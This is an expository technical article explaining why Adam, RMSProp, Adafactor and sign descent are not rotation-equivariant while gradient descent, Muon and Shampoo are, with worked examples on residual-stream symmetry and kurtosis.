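# Why Adam and other per-coordinate adaptive optimizers are not rotation-equivariant

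## Adam, rotations and the coordinates of a network

Kingma and Ba (2014) proposed Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks, as a refinement of gradient descent that takes little extra computation. Gradient descent is the standard method of lowering a network's error through many small corrections to its parameters. Adam gives each parameter its own step size, computed from that parameter's past gradients. As a result, rotating the coordinate system changes the path Adam takes through parameter space, but not the path of plain gradient descent.

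According to *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026), Adam and its close relatives have dominated the training of frontier language models. Newer optimizers treat each weight matrix as a whole, but developers who adopt them often keep Adam-style updates for the model's first and last matrices.

### From gradient descent to Adam

A network computes its output using a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2024) trains a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which is small for a language model. Together, the $d$ parameters of a network form a vector $w$. The loss $f(w)$ is a single number that measures how badly the network does with those parameters. For a language model, the loss is low when the network gives high probability to the words that come next in the text. Training searches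 for a $w$ with low loss.

The gradient of the loss is a vector of $d$ slopes. Its $i$-th entry is the rate at which the loss rises when parameter $i$ alone increases. Taken together, the entries point in the direction of steepest ascent, so gradient descent steps the other way. Computing the gradient on all the training data would cost too much, and in practice each step uses a small random batch (hence "stochastic" gradient descent, or SGD). With $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the rule is

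$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t .$$

Most users add momentum, which replaces the current gradient by a decaying sum of past ones:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, m_t .$$

Momentum accumulates slopes that keep their sign and mostly cancels those that flip from batch to batch. With $\beta = 0.9$, a constant gradient accumulates to ten times its own size. Every operation so far adds whole vectors or multiplies a whole vector by one number, so none treats an entry separately from the others.

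Adam does. It begins with the same gradient $g_t$ and keeps two running averages, both of which start at zero. One averages the gradients themselves:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

The other averages their squares:

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

The square in the second line acts entry by entry, so $v_t$ holds one number per parameter. Kingma and Ba call $m_t$ the first moment and $v_t$ the second moment. Two more lines correct for the start at zero. The first moment becomes

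$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}$$

and the second moment becomes

$$\hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t} .$$

And the last line moves the parameters, again with every operation entry by entry:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The defaults that Kingma and Ba suggest are $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$.

The correction lines matter most at the beginning. After one step, $m_1$ is a tenth of the gradient and $v_1$ is a thousandth of its square, so the uncorrected ratio $m_1/\sqrt{v_1}$ would be about 3.2 in size and the first step would be more than three times too long. With the correction, the ratio is 1 or −1, apart from the small effect of $\epsilon$.

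Suppose the first gradient has two entries, 100 and 0.01. Gradient descent would move one parameter ten thousand times as far as the other, while Adam moves both by 0.001. On later steps, the distance depends on how consistent a parameter's gradient has been. If the gradient keeps its sign and size, the ratio $\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ stays near ±1, but if it flips back and forth, $\hat m_t$ shrinks while $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ does not, and the parameter slows down. The learning rate is therefore roughly a ceiling on how far any parameter moves in one step. In the worst case that Kingma and Ba work out, though, a parameter whose gradient was zero at every earlier step can move about 3.2 times the learning rate at the default settings.

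The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. In coordinates where $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ is much smaller than $\epsilon$, the denominator is close to $\epsilon$, so the step is nearly proportional to the averaged gradient, as in gradient descent with momentum.

RMSProp, an older method, also divides by a running average of squared gradients but lacks the bias correction. Adafactor stores the second moments in compressed form. All of these are per-coordinate adaptive optimizers, which means each parameter gets its own step size from its own past gradients.

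The version now in common use is AdamW, from Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. It changes how Adam handles weight decay, the habit of pulling all parameters slightly toward zero at each step. The older way was to add a penalty on large weights to the loss. The penalty's gradient, $\lambda w$, then went through Adam's division along with everything else, and parameters with a history of large gradients received less decay than the rest. Loshchilov and Hutter took the decay out of the division. In the form now usual,

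$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\, w_{t-1},$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$ as a typical value for language models, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). At a learning rate of 0.001 the decay shrinks every weight by a hundredth of a percent per step. It shrinks the whole vector by one common factor, so it has no dependence on coordinates. Whatever dependence AdamW has comes from the squaring and the division that it shares with Adam.

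### Rotating the parameters

We can picture the loss of a network with only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, as a landscape over a sheet of paper. If the loss is $f = \tfrac12(x^2 + 100y^2)$, the landscape is a long, narrow valley that runs left to right. Changing $x$ moves us along the valley, where the ground hardly rises, while changing $y$ takes us up its steep walls.

If we rotate the landscape by 45 degrees and keep the axes fixed, the valley runs diagonally. Its depth, its shape and the distances between its points are unchanged, but the formula in the new coordinates $u$ and $v$ is $f = \tfrac12(50.5u^2 - 99uv + 50.5v^2)$. Both parameters now have the same curvature, and the difference in steepness between the floor and the walls comes from the cross term $uv$. An optimizer that gives each parameter its own step size could use the difference in curvature between the parameters in the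 original valley, but the rotated valley has no such difference.

In $d$ dimensions, rotating means multiplying by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which satisfies $R^\top R = I$ and so preserves lengths and angles. The term "rotation", used loosely, includes reflections, although Zhang and colleagues exclude them by requiring the determinant to be 1. The standard basis is the coordinate system in which a network's numbers are stored, with one axis per number.

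In a LessWrong post, Caples and Neuhaus illustrate the difference between SGD and Adam with a thought experiment in which a network's parameter space is rotated, the network is trained, and the rotation is then undone. SGD produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. SGD has a property that Adam lacks, called rotation-equivariance, which means that rotating the problem rotates the optimizer's whole path with it.

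Rotation also affects the yardsticks by which one measures a vector. Three of them come up constantly in work on Adam. For the vector $(3, 4)$:

- the ℓ1 norm adds the absolute entries and gives 7;
- the ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the root of the summed squares, and gives 5;
- the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute entry and gives 4.

Rotating the vector onto the first axis gives $(5, 0)$. The ℓ2 norm is still 5, since rotations preserve length, but the ℓ1 norm has fallen from 7 to 5 and the ℓ∞ norm has risen from 4 to 5. These changes can be much larger in high dimensions. A vector of length 1 can have an ℓ∞ norm anywhere from $1/\sqrt d$, when all entries are equal in size, to 1, when only one entry is nonzero. Adam's approximate bound on how far each parameter moves is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of its step. The ℓ2 norm of the same step can be as large as $\eta\sqrt d$.

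### The residual stream

Rotations of the full parameter space are a theoretical tool, and an arbitrary one would generally change how a network behaves. However, one part of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can be rotated without changing the network's output.

A transformer turns each input token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called the embedding. The vector then passes through a series of layers, each of which adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer receives the output of earlier layers only through this stream. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the stream into scores for the possible next tokens.

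Each layer multiplies the stream vector $x$ by a full matrix, does something nonlinear with the result, multiplies by another full matrix and adds the product back:

$$x \;\to\; x + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

The layer is said to "read" the stream through $W_{\text{in}}$ and "write" to it through $W_{\text{out}}$. Suppose we rotate the stream, so that every $x$ becomes $Qx$, and replace $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$. The layer now computes $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx = W_{\text{in}}x$, so the nonlinear part $\sigma$ has the same input and output as before. The layer's output is rotated by $Q$, as it must be to be added to the rotated stream. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that the network is equivalent to the original if we make this change in every layer, rotate the embeddings by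 $Q$, and multiply the output matrix by $Q^\top$ to undo the rotation at the end.

Transformers complicate this by rescaling the stream before each layer, a step that must also work the same way after the rotation. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which depends only on the vector's length, so rotation does not affect it. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which would single out the axes, but one can fold those scales into the next layer's $W_{\text{in}}$, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. They then rotate the stream of a finished model so that its least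 important directions line up with coordinates, and delete those coordinates to make the model smaller.

A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token by itself. In the feed-forward layers, $\sigma$ acts on a vector entry by entry, so rotating the vector before applying $\sigma$ and rotating it back afterward generally changes the result. For example, $\sigma$ is often ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero and so turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. Rotating $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$. Elhage and colleagues say that activations of this kind have a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture encourages the network's features to line up with the axes. They say the residual stream has no privileged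 basis, and neither do the vectors called queries, keys and values that attention layers compute internally.

So in principle, the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary. A rotation of a 768-coordinate stream has 294,528 free angles, and every choice of angles gives a network with the same outputs and the same loss. This doesn't explain how training settles on one of these networks. Their weight matrices contain different numbers, and Adam tracks a second moment for each number separately.

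### Kurtosis

To find out whether the coordinates of a trained network are in fact arbitrary, one needs a measure of how unevenly a vector spreads over its axes. The usual choice is kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a vector with $d$ entries it is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square:

$$\text{kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac1d\sum_i x_i^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}$$

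Textbooks first subtract the mean of the entries. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) skips this step and reports that omitting it makes no qualitative difference.

If every entry is +1 or −1, both averages are 1 and the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. If the entries are independent draws from a Gaussian, the kurtosis is about 3. If only one entry is nonzero, the kurtosis is $d$, or slightly less when one subtracts the mean. Fourth powers make the measure very sensitive to single large entries. If 1,000 entries all have size 1, enlarging one of them to 20 raises the kurtosis from 1 to about 82.

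*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why the benchmark is 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian. If the axes mean nothing, each feature that the network represents should lie along a random direction. The entries of a random direction look like Gaussian samples, because such a direction can be drawn by filling a vector with Gaussian draws and rescaling it to length 1. Activations are sums of many such features, and sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so their kurtosis should be 3. Randomly rotating the vector with one nonzero entry also brings its kurtosis down to about 3 without changing its length, which is why kurtosis can reveal alignment with the axes when a norm such as ℓ2 cannot.

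A kurtosis well above 3 suggests a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, because the features themselves might have Gaussian activations.

Published kurtosis figures are not always directly comparable, because researchers calculate them differently. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah compute kurtosis over the entries of one token's vector, then average over many tokens. He et al. first find the typical size of each coordinate over many inputs, then compute the kurtosis of those sizes. Independent Gaussian entries with equal variance therefore have a kurtosis of 3 by the per-token method but close to 1 by He et al.'s method. Caples and Neuhaus report excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3, so a Gaussian has a value of zero.

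Trained transformers often have a few residual-stream coordinates far larger than the rest, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah came to suspect that Adam causes this. Adam and similar optimizers depend on the coordinate system. Does this dependence change how fast a network trains and which solution it reaches? Does it also produce the heavy-tailed, axis-aligned weights and activations found in trained transformers?

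## Which optimizers are rotation-equivariant, and why Adam is not

To rotate an optimization problem, we have to rotate its starting point and its loss together. Take an orthogonal matrix $R$ and a training run that starts at $w_0$ with loss $f$. The matching run on the rotated problem starts at $Rw_0$ and uses the loss

$$f_R(u) = f(R^\top u).$$

Since $R^\top$ undoes $R$, the point $Rw$ has the same loss in the rotated problem as $w$ has in the original. An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if, for every rotation, loss and starting point, the rotated run is at $Rw_t$ at every step $t$, where $w_t$ is the original run's position at that step. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) defines the property this way and requires both runs to use the same hyperparameters and the same sequence of batches.

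### Gradient descent

By the chain rule, the gradient of the rotated loss is

$$\nabla f_R(u) = R\,\nabla f(R^\top u).$$

At the point $u = Rw$ this equals $R\,\nabla f(w)$, so the gradient rotates along with the point. Now suppose the two runs match after step $t-1$, meaning $u_{t-1} = Rw_{t-1}$. With $g_t$ for the gradient in the original run, the next step of the rotated run is

$$u_t = Rw_{t-1} - \eta R g_t = R\,(w_{t-1} - \eta g_t) = Rw_t,$$

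and the runs still match. They match at the start by construction, so they match forever.

The same proof works with momentum. The momentum buffer is a weighted sum of past gradients. Each of those gradients has a factor of $R$, so the sum does too.

The proof needs $R$ to be orthogonal. Under a general linear change of coordinates $u = Sw$, the gradient is multiplied by the inverse transpose of $S$, which equals $S$ only when $S$ is orthogonal. Gradient descent is therefore equivariant under rotations and reflections, but not under other linear changes of coordinates, such as stretching one axis.

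### Adam's second moment

Only half of this proof holds for Adam. The first moment is a running average of gradients, so it rotates with them. The second moment is a running average of their squared entries. It does not rotate with them, because squaring a vector's entries before rotating it gives a different result from squaring them afterwards.

Adam's first step moves each coordinate by $\eta$ against the sign of its gradient entry, so the step's direction can depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the gradient is $(3, 1)$. Leaving out the common factor $-\eta$, the step is $(1, 1)$. If we first rotate the gradient by 45 degrees, it becomes $(1.41, 2.83)$. The step in the rotated coordinates is again $(1, 1)$, and rotating it back gives $(1.41, 0)$, whereas an equivariant optimizer would have given $(1, 1)$. The two steps are equally long but point 45 degrees apart, one on each side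 of the gradient. Gradient descent, with the same factor left out, gives $(3, 1)$ in both cases.

One might hope to repair this by converting Adam's stored second moments to the new coordinates. That is impossible, because the squares lack something the conversion needs. When we rotate a gradient $(g_1, g_2)$ by 45 degrees, the new squares are

$$\tfrac12(g_1^2 + g_2^2) - g_1g_2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(g_1^2 + g_2^2) + g_1g_2 .$$

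Rotating the gradient $(3, 1)$ counterclockwise by 45° changes its squared coordinates from 9 and 1 to 2 and 8. The gradient $(3, -1)$ also starts with squares 9 and 1, but the same rotation changes them to 8 and 2. The original squares therefore don't determine the rotated ones. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) explains that the squares are the diagonal of the matrix $gg^\top$, and that a rotation mixes this diagonal with the off-diagonal products, which Adam discards. The diagonal alone gives only an approximation of the rotated squares, in this example 5 and 5.

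An optimizer that kept a running average of the whole matrix $gg^\top$ and multiplied the gradient by the inverse square root of that average would be rotation-equivariant. But for the GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the matrix would have about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries.

### The rotations that Adam does respect

Adam is equivariant under signed permutations, which can reorder the parameters and flip their signs. Reordering the parameters reorders Adam's moment estimates and steps in the same way. Flipping a parameter's sign flips its gradient and first moment but leaves its squared gradient unchanged, so its step flips too. Under a signed permutation, Adam therefore follows the original path, reordered and reflected.

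No other rotation has this property for all gradients. Adam's first step (ignoring $\epsilon$) ends at a corner of the cube whose corners have entries $\pm1$, and every corner is the step for some gradient. A rotation with this property must therefore map corners to corners, and the only rotations that map a cube onto itself are the signed permutations. In two dimensions there are eight of them, four rotations by multiples of 90° and four reflections. A randomly drawn rotation has probability zero of being a signed permutation.

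Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, checked this numerically by running Adam on a small matrix problem from one starting point and from transformed copies of it. Over the first 40 steps, the parameters after a signed permutation agreed with the originals to within a relative difference of $3.4 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error. After random rotations, the relative difference reached 0.91. Both kinds of transformation moved the starting point by almost the same distance, so the size of the move cannot explain the gap.

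### Sharing a second moment

The simplest repair is to give all parameters one second moment. Scalar-Adam keeps a running average of the mean squared entry,

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,\frac{\lVert g_t\rVert_2^2}{d},$$

and divides the whole first moment by its square root. Rotation preserves the length of $g_t$, so $v_t$ is the same number in both runs, and the step is a rotated vector divided by a common scalar. Xie and colleagues prove the equivariance of the nearly identical AdaSGD. For the gradient $(3, 1)$ the mean square is 5, and the first step is $(1.34, 0.45)$ in any coordinate system.

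Scalar-Adam is rotation-equivariant, but it gives up the per-coordinate scaling that distinguishes Adam from gradient descent. For a gradient with entries 100 and 0.01, its first step has entries 1.41 and 0.00014 (times the learning rate). The size of the step no longer depends on the scale of the loss, but one parameter still moves ten thousand times as far as the other.

A fix made for computer graphics shares second moments less widely. In *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization*, Ling, Sharp and Jacobson (2022) studied problems whose parameters are positions of points in space, such as the corners of the triangles in a 3D surface. The coordinate axes of a scene are arbitrary, but Adam's first step moves every point along a diagonal of the axes, in a direction like $(1,1,1)$ or $(-1,1,-1)$. When they used Adam to smooth a sphere, it turned into a diamond instead of shrinking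 evenly. In other problems, Adam made surfaces pass through themselves near the axes, and later steps rarely undid the damage.

VectorAdam keeps one second moment per point, a running average of the squared length of that point's gradient. The first step then moves each point by the learning rate in the direction opposite its gradient. For example, the gradient $(3,1)$ is divided by its length to give $(0.95, 0.32)$. Rotating the scene rotates every step, by the same argument as for scalar-Adam, and different points still have separate step sizes. The method also stores fewer numbers than Adam. Unlike scalar-Adam, it is equivariant only to rotations within each point's three coordinates, not to rotations that mix the coordinates of different points.

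### Three things that can be rotated

The claim that an optimizer is "rotation-equivariant" is incomplete unless it specifies what rotates. For neural networks there are three candidates, and the literature uses the same word for all three.

**Rotations of the whole parameter vector** use an $R$ with one row and one column per parameter, so they can mix an entry of the embedding matrix with an entry of the last layer. The definition at the top of the section uses these rotations and is the most demanding. Zhang and colleagues also study layer-wise rotations, which can mix any parameters within a layer but not across layers.

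Multiplying a weight matrix $W$ on the right by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ rotates every row of $W$ in the same way, and multiplying on the left does the same to the columns. The rows of $W$ correspond to the layer's outputs and the columns to its inputs, so these rotations preserve the layer's structure, while arbitrary mixing of the entries does not.

**The shared inner dimension of two multiplied matrices.** If a network uses $U$ and $V$ only through the product $UV^\top$, we can replace them with $UQ$ and $VQ$ for any orthogonal matrix $Q$ without changing the product, because $UQQ^\top V^\top = UV^\top$. This is an internal rotation symmetry, which some papers call a gauge symmetry. An attention head has one because it compares tokens through the product of its query and key matrices. LoRA also has one, because it fine-tunes a network by freezing the original weights and training two thin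 matrices whose product is added to them.

A network's internal symmetry lets us test whether an optimizer is equivariant without rotating the loss. The starting points $(U, V)$ and $(UQ, VQ)$ give the same network function and the same loss. Under an equivariant optimizer, runs from these two points compute the same function at every step. If the functions differ at some step, the optimizer's updates depend on a choice of coordinates that makes no difference to the network.

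Singh gives an example small enough to do by hand. Let $U$ and $V$ be single rows with two entries, let $w = UV^\top$ be their product, a single number, and let the loss be $\tfrac12w^2$. One start has $U = V = (1, 0)$. The other is the same start rotated by 45 degrees, $U = V = (0.707, 0.707)$. Both represent $w = 1$. Take one step with a learning rate of 0.1:

- Gradient descent shrinks every entry by a tenth, and $w$ becomes 0.81 from either start.
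- Adam moves each entry with a nonzero gradient by 0.1. From the first start, both rows become $(0.9, 0)$ and $w = 0.81$. From the rotated start, both become $(0.607, 0.607)$ and $w = 0.737$.

After one step, Adam has turned two equivalent descriptions of the same model into models that differ. Experiments are needed to measure how far apart such pairs end up and to test whether the difference affects what the network learns.

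The gradients of $U$ and $V$ are both multiplied by $Q$ on the right, so an optimizer that is equivariant to rotations on that side of a matrix also respects the internal symmetry. Longer chains of matrices impose a stricter condition. In a product $U_1U_2U_3$, rotating the dimension that $U_2$ shares with $U_1$ rotates $U_2$ on its left, and rotating the dimension it shares with $U_3$ rotates it on its right. The optimizer must therefore be equivariant to rotations on both sides at once. This situation is common in transformers. For example, the value matrix of an attention head has the residual stream on one side and the head's internal dimension on the other.

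### The form of an equivariant matrix update

Which update rules for a matrix pass this test? Singh answers for rules without memory, meaning that the update $\Phi(G)$ depends only on the current gradient matrix $G$. Equivariance on the right then means

$$\Phi(GQ) = \Phi(G)\,Q \quad\text{for every orthogonal } Q .$$

Entrywise rules fail unless they are linear. Suppose the update applies one function $\phi$ to every entry of $G$. Turning by 90 degrees at the origin forces $\phi(0) = -\phi(0)$, so $\phi(0) = 0$. Next take a gradient whose only nonzero row is $(x, 0)$ and rotate it by an angle $\theta$. Its first entry becomes $x\cos\theta$, and equivariance requires

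$$\phi(x\cos\theta) = \phi(x)\cos\theta .$$

Because the cosine takes every value between −1 and 1, shrinking the input by any factor must shrink the output by the same factor. This leaves only $\phi(x) = cx$, which is gradient descent. Taking signs is a nonlinear entrywise rule, and so are the first steps of Adam, with or without $\epsilon$, and RMSProp, so none of them is rotation-equivariant. The same argument rules out Lion, a newer optimizer that steps by the sign of a momentum average. Equivariance has to hold at every step, so an optimizer that fails at the first step is not equivariant, whatever the later averaging does.

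The rules that pass all have one form:

$$\Phi(G) = H(GG^\top)\,G ,$$

where $H$ is any matrix-valued function of $GG^\top$. The characterization comes from Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2021), in *Scalars are universal*, who showed that functions respecting the symmetries of classical physics can be built from the inner products of their inputs. The entries of $GG^\top$ are the inner products between the rows of $G$. Rotation leaves inner products alone, and indeed $(GQ)(GQ)^\top = GG^\top$.

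Rules of this form are equivariant because rotating $G$ leaves $H$ unchanged, so the update rotates with $G$. For the converse, we first use the reflection that fixes every row of $G$ and flips all directions perpendicular to the rows. This reflection does not change $G$, so it cannot change the update, and the update can have no perpendicular part. Each row of the update is therefore a combination of the rows of $G$, so the update is some matrix times $G$. Second, if two gradients have the same inner products between their rows, then one is a rotation of the other, and equivariance allows the same multiplying matrix for both. The multiplier can therefore be chosen to depend only on $GG^\top$.

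When $G$ has a single row, $GG^\top$ is a number, so every equivariant rule must return a multiple of the gradient. The sign step $(1,1)$ is not a multiple of the gradient $(3,1)$, so the failure in the earlier example was unavoidable.

With more rows, the required form allows many different updates. For example, Singh's version of Adam applies VectorAdam's idea to weight matrices by pooling the second moment over each row. On the first step, it divides each row by its root-mean-square size. The squared row lengths are the diagonal entries of $GG^\top$, so this update has the required form. Later steps are also equivariant because a rotation from the right doesn't change the pooled averages. The optimizer is not equivariant to rotations from the left, because they mix rows that have different step sizes.

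A rule can satisfy the theorem and still be a bad optimizer. For example, $\Phi(G) = -G$ has the required form, but using it in place of the gradient would increase the loss. The theorem also doesn't cover optimizers with memory, for which Singh proves equivariance case by case.

### A test on the norm

Many optimizers can be described as steepest descent under a norm. Among all updates with norm at most 1, such an optimizer picks the one that lowers the loss fastest to first order. It is rotation-equivariant if the norm satisfies $\lVert MQ\rVert = \lVert M\rVert$ for every matrix $M$ and every orthogonal $Q$. Rotation then maps the set of allowed updates onto itself, so the best update for the rotated gradient is the rotated best update.

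Gradient descent (with its step scaled to a fixed length) corresponds to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Muon corresponds to the spectral norm, the largest singular value. Rotation leaves both norms unchanged, so both optimizers are rotation-equivariant. Sign descent is not, because it corresponds to the ℓ∞ norm, which changes under rotation. Entrywise norms that sum $p$-th powers also change under rotation, except when $p = 2$.

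Singh adds that when several updates tie for best, the optimizer must break the tie in a rotation-equivariant way. Singh also notes that a norm that passes the test guarantees equivariance, but some equivariant rules, such as $\Phi(G) = -G$, don't come from any norm.

### Muon, Shampoo and SOAP

Muon keeps a momentum matrix $M$ for each layer, with singular value decomposition $M = A\Sigma B^\top$, where the columns of $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. Muon drops $\Sigma$ and steps along $AB^\top$, so every direction present in the momentum gets equal weight. For example, if the momentum is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, the step is the identity. If we rotate $M$ to $MQ$, the decomposition becomes $A\Sigma(Q^\top B)^\top$ and the step becomes $AB^\top Q$, as equivariance requires. Likewise, rotating $M$ to $QM$ changes the step to $QAB^\top$.

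In practice, Muon computes $AB^\top$ approximately, by repeatedly applying a polynomial of the form

$$X \;\to\; \gamma_1X + \gamma_2(XX^\top)X + \gamma_3(XX^\top)^2X .$$

Every term is a function of $XX^\top$ multiplied by $X$. The approximation is thus exactly equivariant, however early one stops it (in exact arithmetic).

Shampoo, an older method, does keep statistics of past gradients. It accumulates two matrices, $L = \sum GG^\top$ for the rows and $R = \sum G^\top G$ for the columns, and its step is

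$$L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4},$$

with a small multiple of the identity added to $L$ and $R$ for stability. For a layer of 768 by 768 weights, $L$ and $R$ together have about 1.2 million entries, compared with 350 billion for the full matrix of products $gg^\top$. Under a rotation on the right, $L$ stays the same and $R$ becomes $Q^\top RQ$. The factors of $Q$ cancel except for one at the end, where it belongs. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, point out that with only the current gradient in $L$ and $R$, Shampoo's step reduces to Muon's $AB^\top$. Some implementations take Shampoo's direction but borrow entrywise step sizes from Adam, and Singh notes that these lose the guarantee.

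SOAP joins Shampoo to Adam. It finds the eigenvectors of Shampoo's two matrices, rotates the gradient into the coordinate system that they define, runs Adam there, and rotates the step back:

$$\text{step} = Q_L\,\mathrm{Adam}(Q_L^\top M\,Q_R)\,Q_R^\top .$$

If the eigenvectors lined up with the standard basis, SOAP would be plain Adam. SOAP also has to update its basis as the gradients change. Khona and colleagues traced spikes in SOAP's training loss at large batch sizes to a lag between the basis and the gradients, and removed the spikes by updating the basis at every step and estimating the statistics differently.

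Singh does not classify SOAP, but an idealized version, with distinct eigenvalues and a basis computed from the gradients from the first step on, is rotation-equivariant on both sides of the matrix. SOAP still applies Adam entrywise, but in a basis of eigenvectors that come from the gradients. If the gradients rotate on either side, the eigenvectors rotate with them, so Adam receives a matrix with the same entries as before. The signs of the eigenvectors are arbitrary, but flipping one only flips signs in Adam's input, and Adam is equivariant under signed permutations.

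Gong and colleagues fit Muon into the same scheme. Without averages and applied to only one side, the scheme rotates the gradient $G$ by the eigenvectors of $GG^\top$, applies a simple optimizer, and rotates back. Using Adam as the simple optimizer gives SOAP, while dividing each row by its length gives Muon. If $G$ has the singular value decomposition $A\Sigma B^\top$, rotating it gives $\Sigma B^\top$, whose rows have the singular values as their lengths. Dividing by those lengths leaves $B^\top$, and rotating back gives $AB^\top$.

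Adafactor also works with rows and columns, but like Adam, it is not rotation-equivariant. It stores the row sums and column sums of the squared gradients, and estimates each entry's second moment as its row sum times its column sum, divided by the total. Multiplying the gradient by a rotation on the right preserves the row sums but changes the column sums. Singh's counterexample uses a diagonal gradient. With diagonal entries 1 and ½, the rows of Adafactor's first step have lengths 1.12 and 2.24. If the gradient is first rotated by 45 degrees, both rows have length 1.41. Rotating a row preserves its length, so the second step is not a rotated copy of the first.

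| Optimizer | Whole parameter vector | One side of a weight matrix | Shared inner dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | yes | yes | yes |
| Scalar-Adam | yes | yes | yes |
| Muon, Shampoo, idealized SOAP | no | yes, either side | yes |
| Adam with row-pooled second moments | no | only rotations within rows | yes, if both matrices' rows run along it |
| Adam, RMSProp, sign descent, Lion, Adafactor | no | no | no |

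Muon's "no" in the first column may be surprising, since papers often present it as free of Adam's dependence on coordinates. If the gradient is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, its entries form the vector $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, which a rotation can turn into $(1.41, 0, 0, 0)$. Muon's step for the original gradient is the identity, with length 1.41, but its step for the rotated gradient is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, with length 1. Rotations preserve length, so the second step can't be a rotation of the first. Muon's step depends on how the parameters are grouped into matrices, though not on the choice of axes within each matrix.

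Muon's equivariance extends only to the matrices it updates. If Adam updates the embedding and output matrices, as it often does, training is not equivariant to rotations of the residual stream, even if Muon updates every matrix in between.

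## When Adam behaves like sign descent

Sign descent, which is steepest descent under the ℓ∞ norm, moves every parameter by the same amount, against the sign of its gradient. Adam's first step does the same, apart from the small effect of $\epsilon$. If we set $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$ to zero, so does every later step. The first moment is then the current gradient, the second moment is its square, and the bias corrections divide by 1:

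$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{g_t}{\sqrt{g_t^2}} = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t).$$

RMSProp uses the plain gradient where Adam uses the first moment, so it reduces to sign descent when $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$ are zero. According to *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (Kunstner, Chen and colleagues, 2023), RMSProp began as an attempt to make sign descent more stable on noisy gradients.

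In practice $\beta_1$ is usually about 0.9 and $\beta_2$ is between 0.95 and 0.999. At these values, gradient noise mostly determines how close Adam comes to sign descent.

### A sign and a shrinkage factor

Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, split Adam's step into a sign and a size. Ignoring $\epsilon$ and the bias corrections, we can divide the top and bottom of the step by $|m|$:

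$$\frac{m}{\sqrt v} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(m)}{\sqrt{v/m^2}} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(m)}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{v-m^2}{m^2}}}.$$

Here $m$ estimates the mean of a parameter's recent gradients and $v$ estimates their mean square, so $v - m^2$ estimates their variance. The fraction under the root is the variance divided by the squared mean. The parameter moves by the full learning rate when this ratio is near zero, and much less when noise dominates the mean.

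Suppose two parameters have gradients that both average 0.01. The first parameter's gradient is exactly 0.01 at every step, so its $m$ and $\sqrt v$ are both 0.01 and it moves by $\eta$ each time. The second's gradient is either 0.11 or −0.09, with equal probability. Its mean square is 0.0101, so $\sqrt v$ is about 0.1005 and the average step is $0.01/0.1005$, or about a tenth, of $\eta$. After 1,000 steps, the first parameter has moved $1000\eta$ and the second about $100\eta$, give or take $30\eta$. Gradient descent would move both equally far on average.

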